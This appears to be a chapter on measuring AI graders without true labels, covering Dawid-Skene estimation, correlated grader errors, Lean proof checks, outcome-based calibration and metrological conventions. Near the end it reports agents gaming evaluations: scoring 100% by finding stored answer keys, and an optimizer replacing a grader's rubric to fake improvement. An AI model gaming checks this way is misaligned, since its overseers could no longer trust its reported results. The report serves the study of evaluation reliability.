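Three raters can be enough to estimate everyone's accuracy from votes alone. Take physicians A, B and C, each equally accurate on good and bad replies, with independent errors. A and B agree on 58% of replies, while C agrees with each of them on 68%. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16 for A and B, and 0.36 for each pair that includes C. Under these assumptions, each of these figures is a product:

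2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are the two physicians' accuracies. Multiplying C's two figures and dividing by the third leaves (2c − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36/0.16 = 0.81, so C is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for A and for B. The team has found its best physician without knowing a single true grade.

The square root of 0.81 can also be negative, which would mean that all three physicians are wrong more often than right. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so the team has to assume that its physicians do better than chance.

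In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a general method that allows any number of raters and grades, and a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. For pass-or-fail grades, it works as follows:

1. Give each reply a starting probability of deserving a pass, such as the share of physicians who passed it.
2. Using these probabilities as weights, estimate how often each physician passes good replies and fails bad ones. The average of the probabilities estimates the share of replies that deserve to pass.
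3. Recalculate each reply's probability. For "good", multiply the share of good replies by each physician's probability of giving their actual verdict on a good reply. Do the same for "bad", then divide the "good" product by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation-maximization. Each round finds error rates that make the observed votes at least as probable as before.

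Step 3 can produce a grade that differs from the majority's. If 70% of replies deserve to pass, and A and B pass a reply that C fails, the product for "good" is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.017. The product for "bad" is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.026. The reply therefore has only a 40% chance of deserving to pass.

The algorithm sorts replies into a fixed number of classes, one for each grade. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a different way to combine graders' scores, points out that this model is wrong if quality is continuous. For a criterion with rating indeterminacy, such as "suitably cautious", the algorithm would still assign every reply a probability that its true grade is a pass, even if no single grade is correct.

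### Hui and Walter's two populations

Two raters' votes on a single set of replies are not enough to estimate all five unknowns, which are the share of good replies and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The votes fall into four combinations of pass and fail, but the shares add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. In 1980 S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that a second population can supply the missing information. Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in two groups with very different rates of infection.

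If the raters' error rates are the same in both sets, a second set of replies adds three observed shares but only one unknown, the share of good replies in that set. There are then six observed shares and six unknowns.

| Design | Shares observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one set | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two sets | 6 | 6 |
| Three raters, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Two raters, two sets, correlated errors | 6 | 8 |
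| Three raters, one set, correlated errors in every pair | 7 | 13 |

In the last two rows, each pair of raters can have one correlation on good replies and another on bad ones, so the counts no longer balance.

Having as many equations as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient. If both sets have the same share of good replies, the second set only repeats the first set's equations. A team could make the shares differ by taking one set from a strong chatbot and the other from a weak one, but then the raters' error rates may also differ between the sets, as Mistral Large's did in Fiedler's biology test.

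Teams with too few raters need information from outside the votes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid and Skene's algorithm with two AI classifiers. It started the algorithm from 400 human annotations, which it treated as a gold standard, and assumed that the classifiers are more often right than wrong. Labels from two classifiers on one set of items cannot determine the classifiers' error rates, however many items they label, so the result depends on the human annotations and that assumption.

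### What a 22% disagreement rate can mean

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. Two physicians who grade a reply as good or bad disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has accuracy a on both good and bad replies, and their errors are independent, this happens on a fraction 2a(1 − a) of replies. Setting that equal to 0.22 gives an accuracy of about 87%.

If their errors have a correlation r, they differ less often at the same accuracy:

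share of replies on which they differ = 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

The same 22% is then compatible with much lower accuracies.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 replies | Accuracy of each physician |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 132 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 217 | 67% |
| 0.56 | 390 | 50% |

In every row, each physician is wrong on 110 replies that the other gets right. The rows differ only in how many replies both get wrong, and those replies look exactly like the ones both get right.

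A third rater does not solve this problem if two of the three share errors. Suppose a physician and two AI graders are each right 80% of the time, and the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the physician's. The graders agree with each other on 84% of replies, and each agrees with the physician on 68%. The three-rater calculation then estimates accuracy at 91% for both graders and 72% for the physician. Three equally good raters appear to differ by almost 20 points, and the model fits the agreement rates perfectly, so the team sees no sign of the error. If two physicians shared errors and a single grader's errors were independent, the calculation would make the grader look worse than the physicians.

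### How far graders share their errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine AI graders from seven model families. The graders labeled 1,000 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item, and the paper counted any answer that differed from the human majority as an error. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. By the formula behind the panel-variance floor, nine such graders are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

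All nine graders gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The majority vote was right on 72% of all items, but would have been right on about 94% if graders with the same individual error rates had erred independently. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%. It gained 0.8 points on a second dataset and made practically no difference on two others.

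Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench, where graders pick the better of two replies and the benchmark supplies the correct choice. Asking the graders to reason step by step before answering the MNLI items raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Newer and more accurate graders do not seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs, and each was right on 91% to 93%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large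 Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models, but there a shared developer made a substantial difference.

These measurements depend on the benchmarks' labels being right. When a label is wrong, every grader that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. Suppose graders are right 96% of the time and make independent errors, on a benchmark where 4% of the labels are wrong. They would appear to be right 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used ten weaker open-weight graders, which make so many real errors that label errors affect the correlation less. Part of the 0.56 correlation among the strongest models could therefore come from wrong labels.

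The same ambiguity affects comparisons between graders and people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities without any text, with three language models on nine sets of human-graded outputs. When Jev was confident but differed from the human label, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven sets with graded scales, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a habit common to all the graders, such as harsher grading, could produce this pattern. If a team pooled the votes, Dawid and Skene's algorithm would attribute most of the disagreement to human error, whichever explanation was correct.

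### Shared errors among experts

There is much less evidence on experts' shared errors, because measuring those errors requires true grades that don't come from experts. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes, compared with two to two and a half for the nine graders. But Kohli drew labels at random from each item's pool of 100 without tracking who gave them, so the estimate can't show whether particular people make the same mistakes. The haemophilia sentence in Aroyo and Welty's study showed that at least some experts do.

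In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 AI models graded the same Thai bar-exam essays. On the contested answers, one examiner gave scores in a different range from the other two. Twenty-two models gave scores close to those of the two who agreed, three fell in between, and only one came close to the examiner in the minority. These results hint at dependence between experts and models, but they don't measure shared error, because nobody knows which reading of the answers was right. An algorithm that treated all 29 graders as independent would assign near certainty to the lone examiner being wrong, even though the 22 models may have contributed little more than one additional opinion.

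Repeated grades from a single model add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as one to two independent ratings. Treating the ten as independent made the estimated error rates too low and the uncertainty ranges too narrow.

### Modelling the dependence

Statisticians can include shared errors in their statistical model. *CARE* (2026) models true quality along with hidden factors that influence all the graders, such as a preference for long or formal replies. Other methods group raters by source and assume that only raters in the same group share errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this assumption suits crowdworkers better than AI models, because overlapping training data and reused prompts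 link the errors of almost every pair of AI models.

Models that don't assume graders err independently instead assume a particular form of dependence between them. If every grader favors long replies, no one can tell from the votes alone whether their shared factor is length or quality. Someone has to decide which factor counts as quality, or supply some replies with known grades.

With enough known grades, a team could learn the dependence directly by recording in a table how often the true grade is a pass for each combination of votes. But seven graders who each vote pass or fail can produce 128 combinations, and most of them will have few labelled examples or none. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler models in 20 combinations of dataset and label budget. The simpler models had lower error in 16, though the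 difference was statistically clear in only 11. On artificial data where the right answer depended on six graders jointly, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as labels were added.

Labels can also make weak graders useful. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, estimated the probability that each answer in a pair was the better one, using either every available grader or only the five most accurate. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 had a log-loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. A grader that is right on only 30% of yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right on 70% if its answers are reversed, but a team needs trusted labels to know which graders to reverse.

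### Methods that claim less

A team can also drop the assumption that raters err independently and settle for a set of possible accuracies instead of a single estimate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) finds every set of accuracies consistent with the raters' answers, including those that involve correlated errors. If two raters differ on 22% of replies, at least one is wrong on each of those replies, so they cannot both be more than 89% accurate. A team that requires 90% accuracy from each then knows that at least one has failed, although it may not know which.

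Agreement between graders cannot establish that they are accurate, even though disagreement can rule out high accuracy in this way. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) that, without further assumptions, any number of votes from any number of graders is compatible with any share of good replies, from 0% to 100%. Their proof uses the possibility that graders vote in exactly the same way on good replies as on bad ones, in which case the votes contain no information about which are which. Assuming that good replies receive at least as many passes as bad ones does not help, because they could still receive the same number.

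Limits on the grader's error rates do help. Suppose the team can show that its grader passes at least a share a of good replies and fails at least a share b of bad ones. If the grader's pass rate is p, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If the grader passes 60% of replies, and the team knows only that it passes at least 90% of the good ones and fails at least 80% of the bad ones, between 50% and 67% deserve to pass. The rule also works for a combination of graders. If nine graders unanimously pass half of all replies, and at least 90% of unanimous passes are right, then at least 45% of replies deserve to pass, whatever the correlation between the graders.

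Chen and colleagues tried this on toxicity labels from three AI models. Recording which model gave each label, instead of only counting votes, cut the range's width by about half. But a and b have to come from a calibration outside the votes.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of grader verdicts. They find the failure rate and grader error rates that make all the data most probable, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no limits on the error rates. Splitting the outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating each part separately raised the reduction to about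 30% at best, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

Shen and colleagues show that fixing the grader's error rates at wrong values biases the result, and that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, the assumed false-alarm rate matters most. If 2% of replies are failures, a small error in that rate biases the result 49 times as much as an equal error in the assumed share of failures that the grader catches.

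*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set in a similar way to limit the chance of wrongly certifying a model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to common significance tests and requires at least 15 human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests run directly on graders' numerical scores were sometimes most likely to report a false difference when human–AI agreement was "almost perfect". All three methods protect a team from the grader's errors but treat the human labels as true.

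### Independence in place of a standard

More raters can reveal some kinds of dependence. Four raters on one set of replies give 15 observed shares for nine unknowns, so a model that assumes independence may fail to fit. But poor fit won't reveal a mistake that all the raters share. If every physician and every grader overlooks a missing warning about kidney function, replies without the warning will receive the same votes as good ones. The algorithm will classify them as good, fit the votes well and report a small uncertainty.

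The algorithm finds the set of grades that would make the raters' remaining errors independent. Calling these the true grades requires assuming that the raters have nothing in common except their view of the truth. That assumption is the main substitute for the primary standard. The method also assumes that each reply has one true grade and that raters do better than chance, and Hui and Walter's design assumes that the raters' error rates don't change between sets.

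The main assumption is that raters make errors independently. A team can test this for false statements by running the week-long check on a random sample of replies and counting how often its raters are wrong about the same reply, but for "suitably cautious" it has to accept the assumption untested.

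## The view that checks and outcomes should replace expert opinion

The week-long check of a chatbot's reply can reveal errors that all the raters share because it relies on the clinical literature rather than another vote. Some researchers want every reference to rest on something other than opinion. A team would calibrate its grader on outputs that can be checked this way, for example with a proof checker, software tests or a later event, and then use it on outputs that can't.

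A reference based on checks or outcomes can contradict every expert at once. If it is nearly always right, a grader's agreement with it is nearly the same as the grader's accuracy, and the team no longer has to guess how good its physicians are. A team can also plant a known error in a correct reply, which gives it an answer that doesn't depend on opinion.

### What a proof checker found in the experts' work

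Mathematics has the strictest check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked down to the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that software usually checks them. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses,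 but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) recounts how Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof relies on. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it in a different way.

For forty years, the published record had the right conclusion but a faulty argument. A grader that correctly rejected the 1986 proof would have scored worse against that record, just as the perfect grader did against a fallible physician. A grader that judged only whether the theorem was true could have been right and still agreed with the record. How good experts are as a reference therefore depends on whether the grader has to judge the argument or only the conclusion.

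### Scoring graders of written proofs

Most proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot read. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, found a way to label such proofs with Lean's help:

1. A Claude model tries to prove a theorem in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of prose with a matching piece of Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes are genuine.
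2. Lean checks the code in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model call decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code. It may try once to repair the code. The researchers keep a failed proof only if the call blames the mathematics.

They then tested AI graders on 200 of these proofs, half of them correct. A grader got credit for a proof only if it labelled every step correctly. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did so on 72% to 80% of the proofs. All four mislabelled at least one step in the same 26 proofs.

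The graders may all have misjudged those 26 proofs, or the labels may be wrong. Lean checks the code, but the label applies to the sentence, which can be sound even when its code is faulty. To see how often this happens, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then dropped the kinds of failure that mostly came from the code. In the two largest kinds they kept, Opus 5 still considered 26 of 60 flagged steps sound.

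The "correct" labels are therefore much more trustworthy than the "incorrect" ones. The evidence for this also comes from an AI grader, one of the four that the researchers scored against these labels, so trust in the labels depends on a model's judgment as well as on the proof checker.

A failed software test is good evidence of a fault, but a passed test may only mean that nobody tested for the fault. A team that uses any check as a reference therefore needs separate error rates for the check's passes and fails.

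In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built their reference from 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. GPT-5.4 mini, as the grader, missed roughly 40% of them, even when the researchers pooled eight runs per paper. False alarms are harder to count, because a passage that the grader flags may contain an error that the author has never noticed.

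### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can check a proof only against the statement that somebody has written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a natural way of writing it in Lean also allows zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove.

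OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A team that treated accepted Lean code as proof of the main theorem would mislabel about 13% of these papers as formally proved.

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found smaller differences, none of which revealed an error, between Anthropic's proof and the papers it draws on. Both theorems are proved, but a team calibrating a grader of written arguments cannot label an argument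 "correct" just because Lean accepted a different argument for the same theorem.

Defenders of formal checks can answer that reading a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. The statement of the classification is harder to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reported no known careful check of the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The reference still depends on human judgment, but much less than refereeing 15,000 pages does.

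The same problem arises in software. The benchmark *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether models can repair real programs and prove that the repair meets a specification. A specification can be so weak that any program meets it. The benchmark therefore screens out such specifications, then has an AI agent search for cases in which an accepted repair still behaves wrongly.

### Forecasts that events settle

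Forecasting questions can be written in ordinary language and still be scored against outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has AI systems and professional forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events, then scores them on what happens, so nobody has to decide which forecasts sound reasonable. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

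But events are a noisy reference, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance to something that doesn't happen may have been right to do so. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the professionals' real advantage could be anywhere from about −6 to +6 points. Adding questions would narrow that range, but an error that all the experts share remains however many experts are added.

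The scores also lack a fixed unit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Scores can rank forecasters who answered the same questions, but they do not measure any forecaster's absolute skill.

The chatbot team could turn its criterion about harm into a forecast by having the grader estimate, for each reply, the probability that a patient who reads it will need hospital care within 30 days. The team would then compare the estimates with hospital records. But patients go to hospital for many reasons, and some ignore what they read. By the time the team has enough admissions to check the estimates, it may have replaced both the chatbot and the grader. A randomized trial comparing two versions of the chatbot could account for other causes of admission, but it would take even longer.

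### Learning from what happened to the code

Software companies get their outcomes much faster. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, use them to calibrate graders of AI-written code at Meta. Their method rewrites the grader's instructions, which a metrologist would call adjustment:

1. The grader judges a training set of code changes, and the program compares its verdicts with what happened to each change.
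2. For every mismatch, a language model reads the grader's reasoning and proposes edits to its instructions. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, so that the grader doesn't drift toward rejecting everything.
3. After at most five rounds, the program keeps the instructions that did best on a separate set of changes.

The researchers measure success with Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance:

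π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two random draws from the pooled verdicts and outcomes would match. Correcting for it matters here because most changes are good. In a test set of 85 changes, 13 failed hidden tests. A grader that passed every change would agree with the tests 85% of the time, but its π would be −0.08.

On this set, calibration raised the grader's π from 0.36 to 0.60. The share of failures it caught rose from 50% to 64%, and the share of its fail grades that were correct rose from 42% to 68%. Moving the pass mark without changing the instructions could not have raised π above 0.42.

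These graders could compare each change with the one that Meta's engineers had made. Without that comparison, a calibrated grader caught only 5 of 13 failures in another set. Two teams of engineers also missed most failures. They spent about five minutes on each change, and of 36 that had failed the tests, one team recognized three as incorrect and the other recognized four. The tests exposed faults that expert readers missed, as advocates of such checks would expect. But instructions cannot help a grader detect a fault if the grader has no evidence of it.

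*AutoRefine* therefore includes a second model, the teacher, which receives the grader's inputs and the outcome. If the teacher can't explain the outcome from the code, it drops the change from the training set. On the set with 13 failures and 72 passes, it would have dropped 12 failures and no passes. When the teacher can't explain so many failures, the grader may need more information rather than better instructions.

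The teacher removes only some wrong labels. When the researchers deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of 185 changes, the teacher reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. It kept 19 of the 22 bad changes whose labels had been flipped to "pass", because they looked fine.

Many changes have no tests, so the researchers also used a simpler outcome, whether engineers merged or abandoned a change. But engineers often abandon changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. Reviewers gave a reason for abandoning 57 of the changes, and only 27 of those reasons concerned a problem visible in the code. Other reasons included that the change was a duplicate or that newer work had replaced it.

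On 17 recent changes, recalibrating a grader on these outcomes raised the number of outcomes it matched from 10 to 13 and its π from 0.16 to 0.51. The 95% interval for the gain in π runs from 0.00 to 0.74. On 16 changes from an older version of the workflow, the number of matches fell from 12 to 8.

Merging is also a human decision, so an outcome based on it can still depend on expert opinion. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) used pairs of versions from 218 contributions to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In each pair, reviewers had sent back the first version and accepted a later one. Six AI graders gave the accepted version the higher score between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time. The graders scored qualities such as clarity, which Lean does not check, and were measured against the reviewers' taste.

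### Commutability

Calibrating a grader on outputs that can be checked, then using it on outputs that can't, has a close parallel in laboratory medicine. A hospital calibrates a blood analyser with a manufactured serum of known concentration, then uses it on patients' blood. This works only if the analyser responds to the serum as it does to the blood, a property called commutability.

Suppose a serum is correctly certified as containing 200 units of a substance, but its preservative makes one analyser read 220. The same analyser reads patients' blood correctly. If a technician divides all the analyser's readings by 1.1 to match the certificate, this corrects the serum's reading but makes every patient's result 9% too low.

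Checkable outputs can mislead a team in the same way. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good replies and fails 90% of bad ones when the fault is a wrong dose, which the team can look up. When the fault is harder to define, it still passes 95% of good replies but fails only 60% of bad ones. If 20% of these harder replies are bad, the grader will pass 84% of them. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the dosage replies gives an estimate of 87% good replies when the truth is 80%, and looking up more doses would not fix the error.

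Shahidi and colleagues suggest that a grader calibrated on code changes with tests can also score similar changes without tests. But they acknowledge that the changes tests can't verify are mostly of particular kinds, such as clean-ups and performance improvements. A grader may well make different mistakes on those.

Laboratories can test commutability without knowing the true values of the patients' samples. They measure the serum and the patients' blood with two methods and check whether the methods differ by the same amount on both. A team can do something similar with two graders. *LeanPRM* comes close to such a test because it scores the same graders on proofs with Lean-based labels and on Olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. The two sets of scores use different accuracy measures, so only the graders' rankings can be compared between the two sets.

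| Grader | Proofs with Lean-based labels | Proofs graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 83.2 |
| Small model trained on Lean-based labels | 74.7 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 80.7 |

The small model beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 3 points on the first set and trails it by 14 on the second. It may have learned quirks of the Lean-based labels during training, including their mistakes. The order of the best three graders also changes, although none of them had that training. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise does not name a best grader, because the leader changes from one benchmark to another. If rankings shift this much within mathematics, a team has little reason to assume that accuracy on proofs carries over to medical advice.

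A stable ranking of graders would be weaker evidence than it seems, because two graders that overlook the same kind of fault in open-ended replies will lose accuracy together, and the difference between them will stay the same.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A check can also become unreliable once a system is optimized to pass it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports cases from months of running programs that automatically improve AI agents and graders. Some agents scored 100% by finding stored answer keys, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, an optimizer replaced a grader's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then produced no usable scores, so the surrounding software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. The typical error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the program accepted the placeholder as an improvement.

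Incorrect labels are dangerous for the same reason. When a faulty data pipeline reversed a correct label, an optimizer deleted valid compliance rules to match the reversed label.

Wahi still wants any failed mechanical check to veto a change, even if an AI grader approves it. A change that passes the checks must also satisfy the grader and must not lower the measured pass rate. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

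### Outcomes that nobody can wait for

Some graders judge whether an AI system's output could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether an agent's plan would let it escape human control. Nobody can calibrate these graders by letting the outcome happen. A team can use simulations or harmless substitutes, but then it has to ask whether the grader responds to those as it would to real cases.

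Precautions hide outcomes even when the harm is less extreme. Suppose the health service's grader fails 80 of 1,000 replies, and the service withholds them. Of the 920 that it sends, 9 harm a patient. The service knows that about 1% of the passed replies were harmful, but it can't tell how many of the 80 would have been. The grader caught 10% of the harmful replies if only one of the 80 was harmful, and 90% if all of them were. To find out, the service would have to send patients replies that its grader marked as dangerous.

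### Judgments that no check can settle

In these cases a fact exists, but safety or ethics prevents anyone from observing it. Other facts can't be observed even in principle, such as whether a particular patient would have done better with a different reply, because the patient received only one. A trial gives the average difference between two kinds of reply, but that average may not hold for that patient.

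Some judgments depend at least partly on what people value, and no further observation would settle that part. A large trial could show that a more cautious chatbot prevents two hospital admissions per 10,000 patients and sends 300 others to a doctor unnecessarily. It could not show whether the chatbot is suitably cautious, because that depends on how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to prevent one admission. What people value also partly determines whether a political answer is fair, a story is moving or a research question deserves a year's work.

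A team can make a vague criterion easier to check by replacing it with a narrower one. For example, "suitably cautious" might become "tells patients with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen", which almost any reader can verify. Someone still has to decide that caution should mean this, and the people who rely on the grades have to accept that decision.

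## The view that the reference can be fixed by convention

When metrologists have no independently defined quantity to measure against, they often agree on a procedure or an object, treat its result as correct, and work to keep it stable. The prototype kilogram worked this way until 2019. Such a reference is conventional because it holds only as long as the parties agree to use it.

On this view, the chatbot team needs an agreed way of grading caution that gives the same result next year and in another hospital. It doesn't have to discover what "suitably cautious" really means. Unlike an expert consensus grade, which is an estimate and can miss the true grade, a grade fixed by convention is correct by definition. The only possible errors are departures from what the parties agreed. The team can then state how far its grader is from the reference, which it could not do while the reference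 itself was in doubt.

### Six kinds of reference for medical tests

Laboratory medicine relies heavily on conventions because many substances in blood are too complex to define as an amount of a pure chemical. The international standard ISO 17511:2020 sets out six calibration hierarchies for medical tests. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains each one.

| Level | What stands at the top | Traceable to SI units? | Example |
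|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A certified pure material and a reference procedure | Yes | Creatinine, a marker of kidney function |
| 2 | A reference procedure that defines the quantity | Yes | Activity of liver enzymes |
| 3 | A reference procedure and the particular calibrator it uses, which together define the quantity | Yes | HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar |
| 4 | An agreed stored material | No | Hormones reported in International Units |
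| 5 | An agreed protocol for making different tests match | No | Thyroid-stimulating hormone |
| 6 | A manufacturer's own material or procedure | No | A new marker that only one company measures |

A level 1 chain resembles the workshop's chain. A metrology institute establishes the purity of a batch of creatinine and uses a weighed amount to make a solution. A reference laboratory uses the solution to assign a creatinine value to pooled human plasma. A manufacturer uses the plasma to set the value of the calibrator it sells, and a hospital uses that calibrator to measure creatinine in a patient's blood.

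Convention already plays a part at level 3, although the results are traceable to SI units. The reference procedure for HbA1c detects a fragment of haemoglobin rather than the whole molecule, so somebody had to decide which fragment to use. At level 5, manufacturers measure the same patient samples, and each works out a formula that brings its results into line with the agreed values, without anyone having to show that those values are right.

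### When the procedure is the definition

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, and laboratories measure its activity by how fast the reaction runs. The speed depends on temperature, acidity and the other chemicals present, so two laboratories can compare results only if they measure under the same conditions. Theodorsson describes the agreed reference procedure as an integral part of what the laboratories are measuring. The procedure has to specify the equipment, reagents, reaction conditions and calculation in enough detail for any qualified laboratory to reproduce it.

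Suppose a blood sample shows an enzyme activity of 40 units at 37 °C and 25 units at 30 °C. Both figures are correct, and it makes no sense to ask which is the sample's real activity. But once everyone agrees to measure at 37 °C, the reference value is 40, and a laboratory that follows the procedure and gets 36 is 10% too low.

The same could be true of caution. Two careful physicians may disagree about a reply because they follow different procedures, just as laboratories working at different temperatures get different results. If the team specifies the rubric, the graders' training and the rule for combining their verdicts, it can measure the error when a physician departs from the procedure. But an agreed procedure does not make a quantity useful. Doctors order enzyme tests because studies of patients have linked high activity to liver damage, and a health service would need similar evidence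 that its caution score is related to patients' welfare.

### When a stored material is the definition

For many vaccines and hormones, the reference is a stored batch of ampoules. The World Health Organization (WHO) establishes such batches as International Standards and assigns each a value in International Units. *Availability and use of Standards in vaccine development* describes these standards as the highest order of standard and their assigned values as arbitrary.

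WHO released a reference standard for COVID-19 antibodies in December 2020. Each ampoule holds the freeze-dried equivalent of 0.25 mL of plasma pooled from eleven people who had recovered, according to *Calibration of two validated SARS-CoV-2 pseudovirus neutralization assays for COVID-19 vaccine evaluation*. WHO declared that an ampoule contains 250 units of neutralizing activity, the ability to stop the virus from infecting cells. The original plasma therefore has 1,000 units per mL.

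In the simplest case, a laboratory measures a patient's serum and the WHO material in the same way and takes the ratio. If the serum still works at twice the dilution, it has 2,000 units per mL. A laboratory with a less sensitive test may get quite different dilutions, but it reports the same result as long as the ratio is also two.

Two countries can each fix a reference by convention and measure consistently for years without anyone noticing that their units differ. China gave its first SARS-CoV-2 antibody standard a value of 1,000 units per mL, and a group of eight American laboratories gave theirs 200. Measured against the WHO standard, the American material is about 30% stronger than the Chinese, although the assigned values suggest it is only a fifth as strong. *The Serological Sciences Network (SeroNet) for COVID-19* reports 815 International Units per mL for the American material,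 and *The first Chinese national standards for SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibody* reports 629 for the Chinese.

### The standard observer

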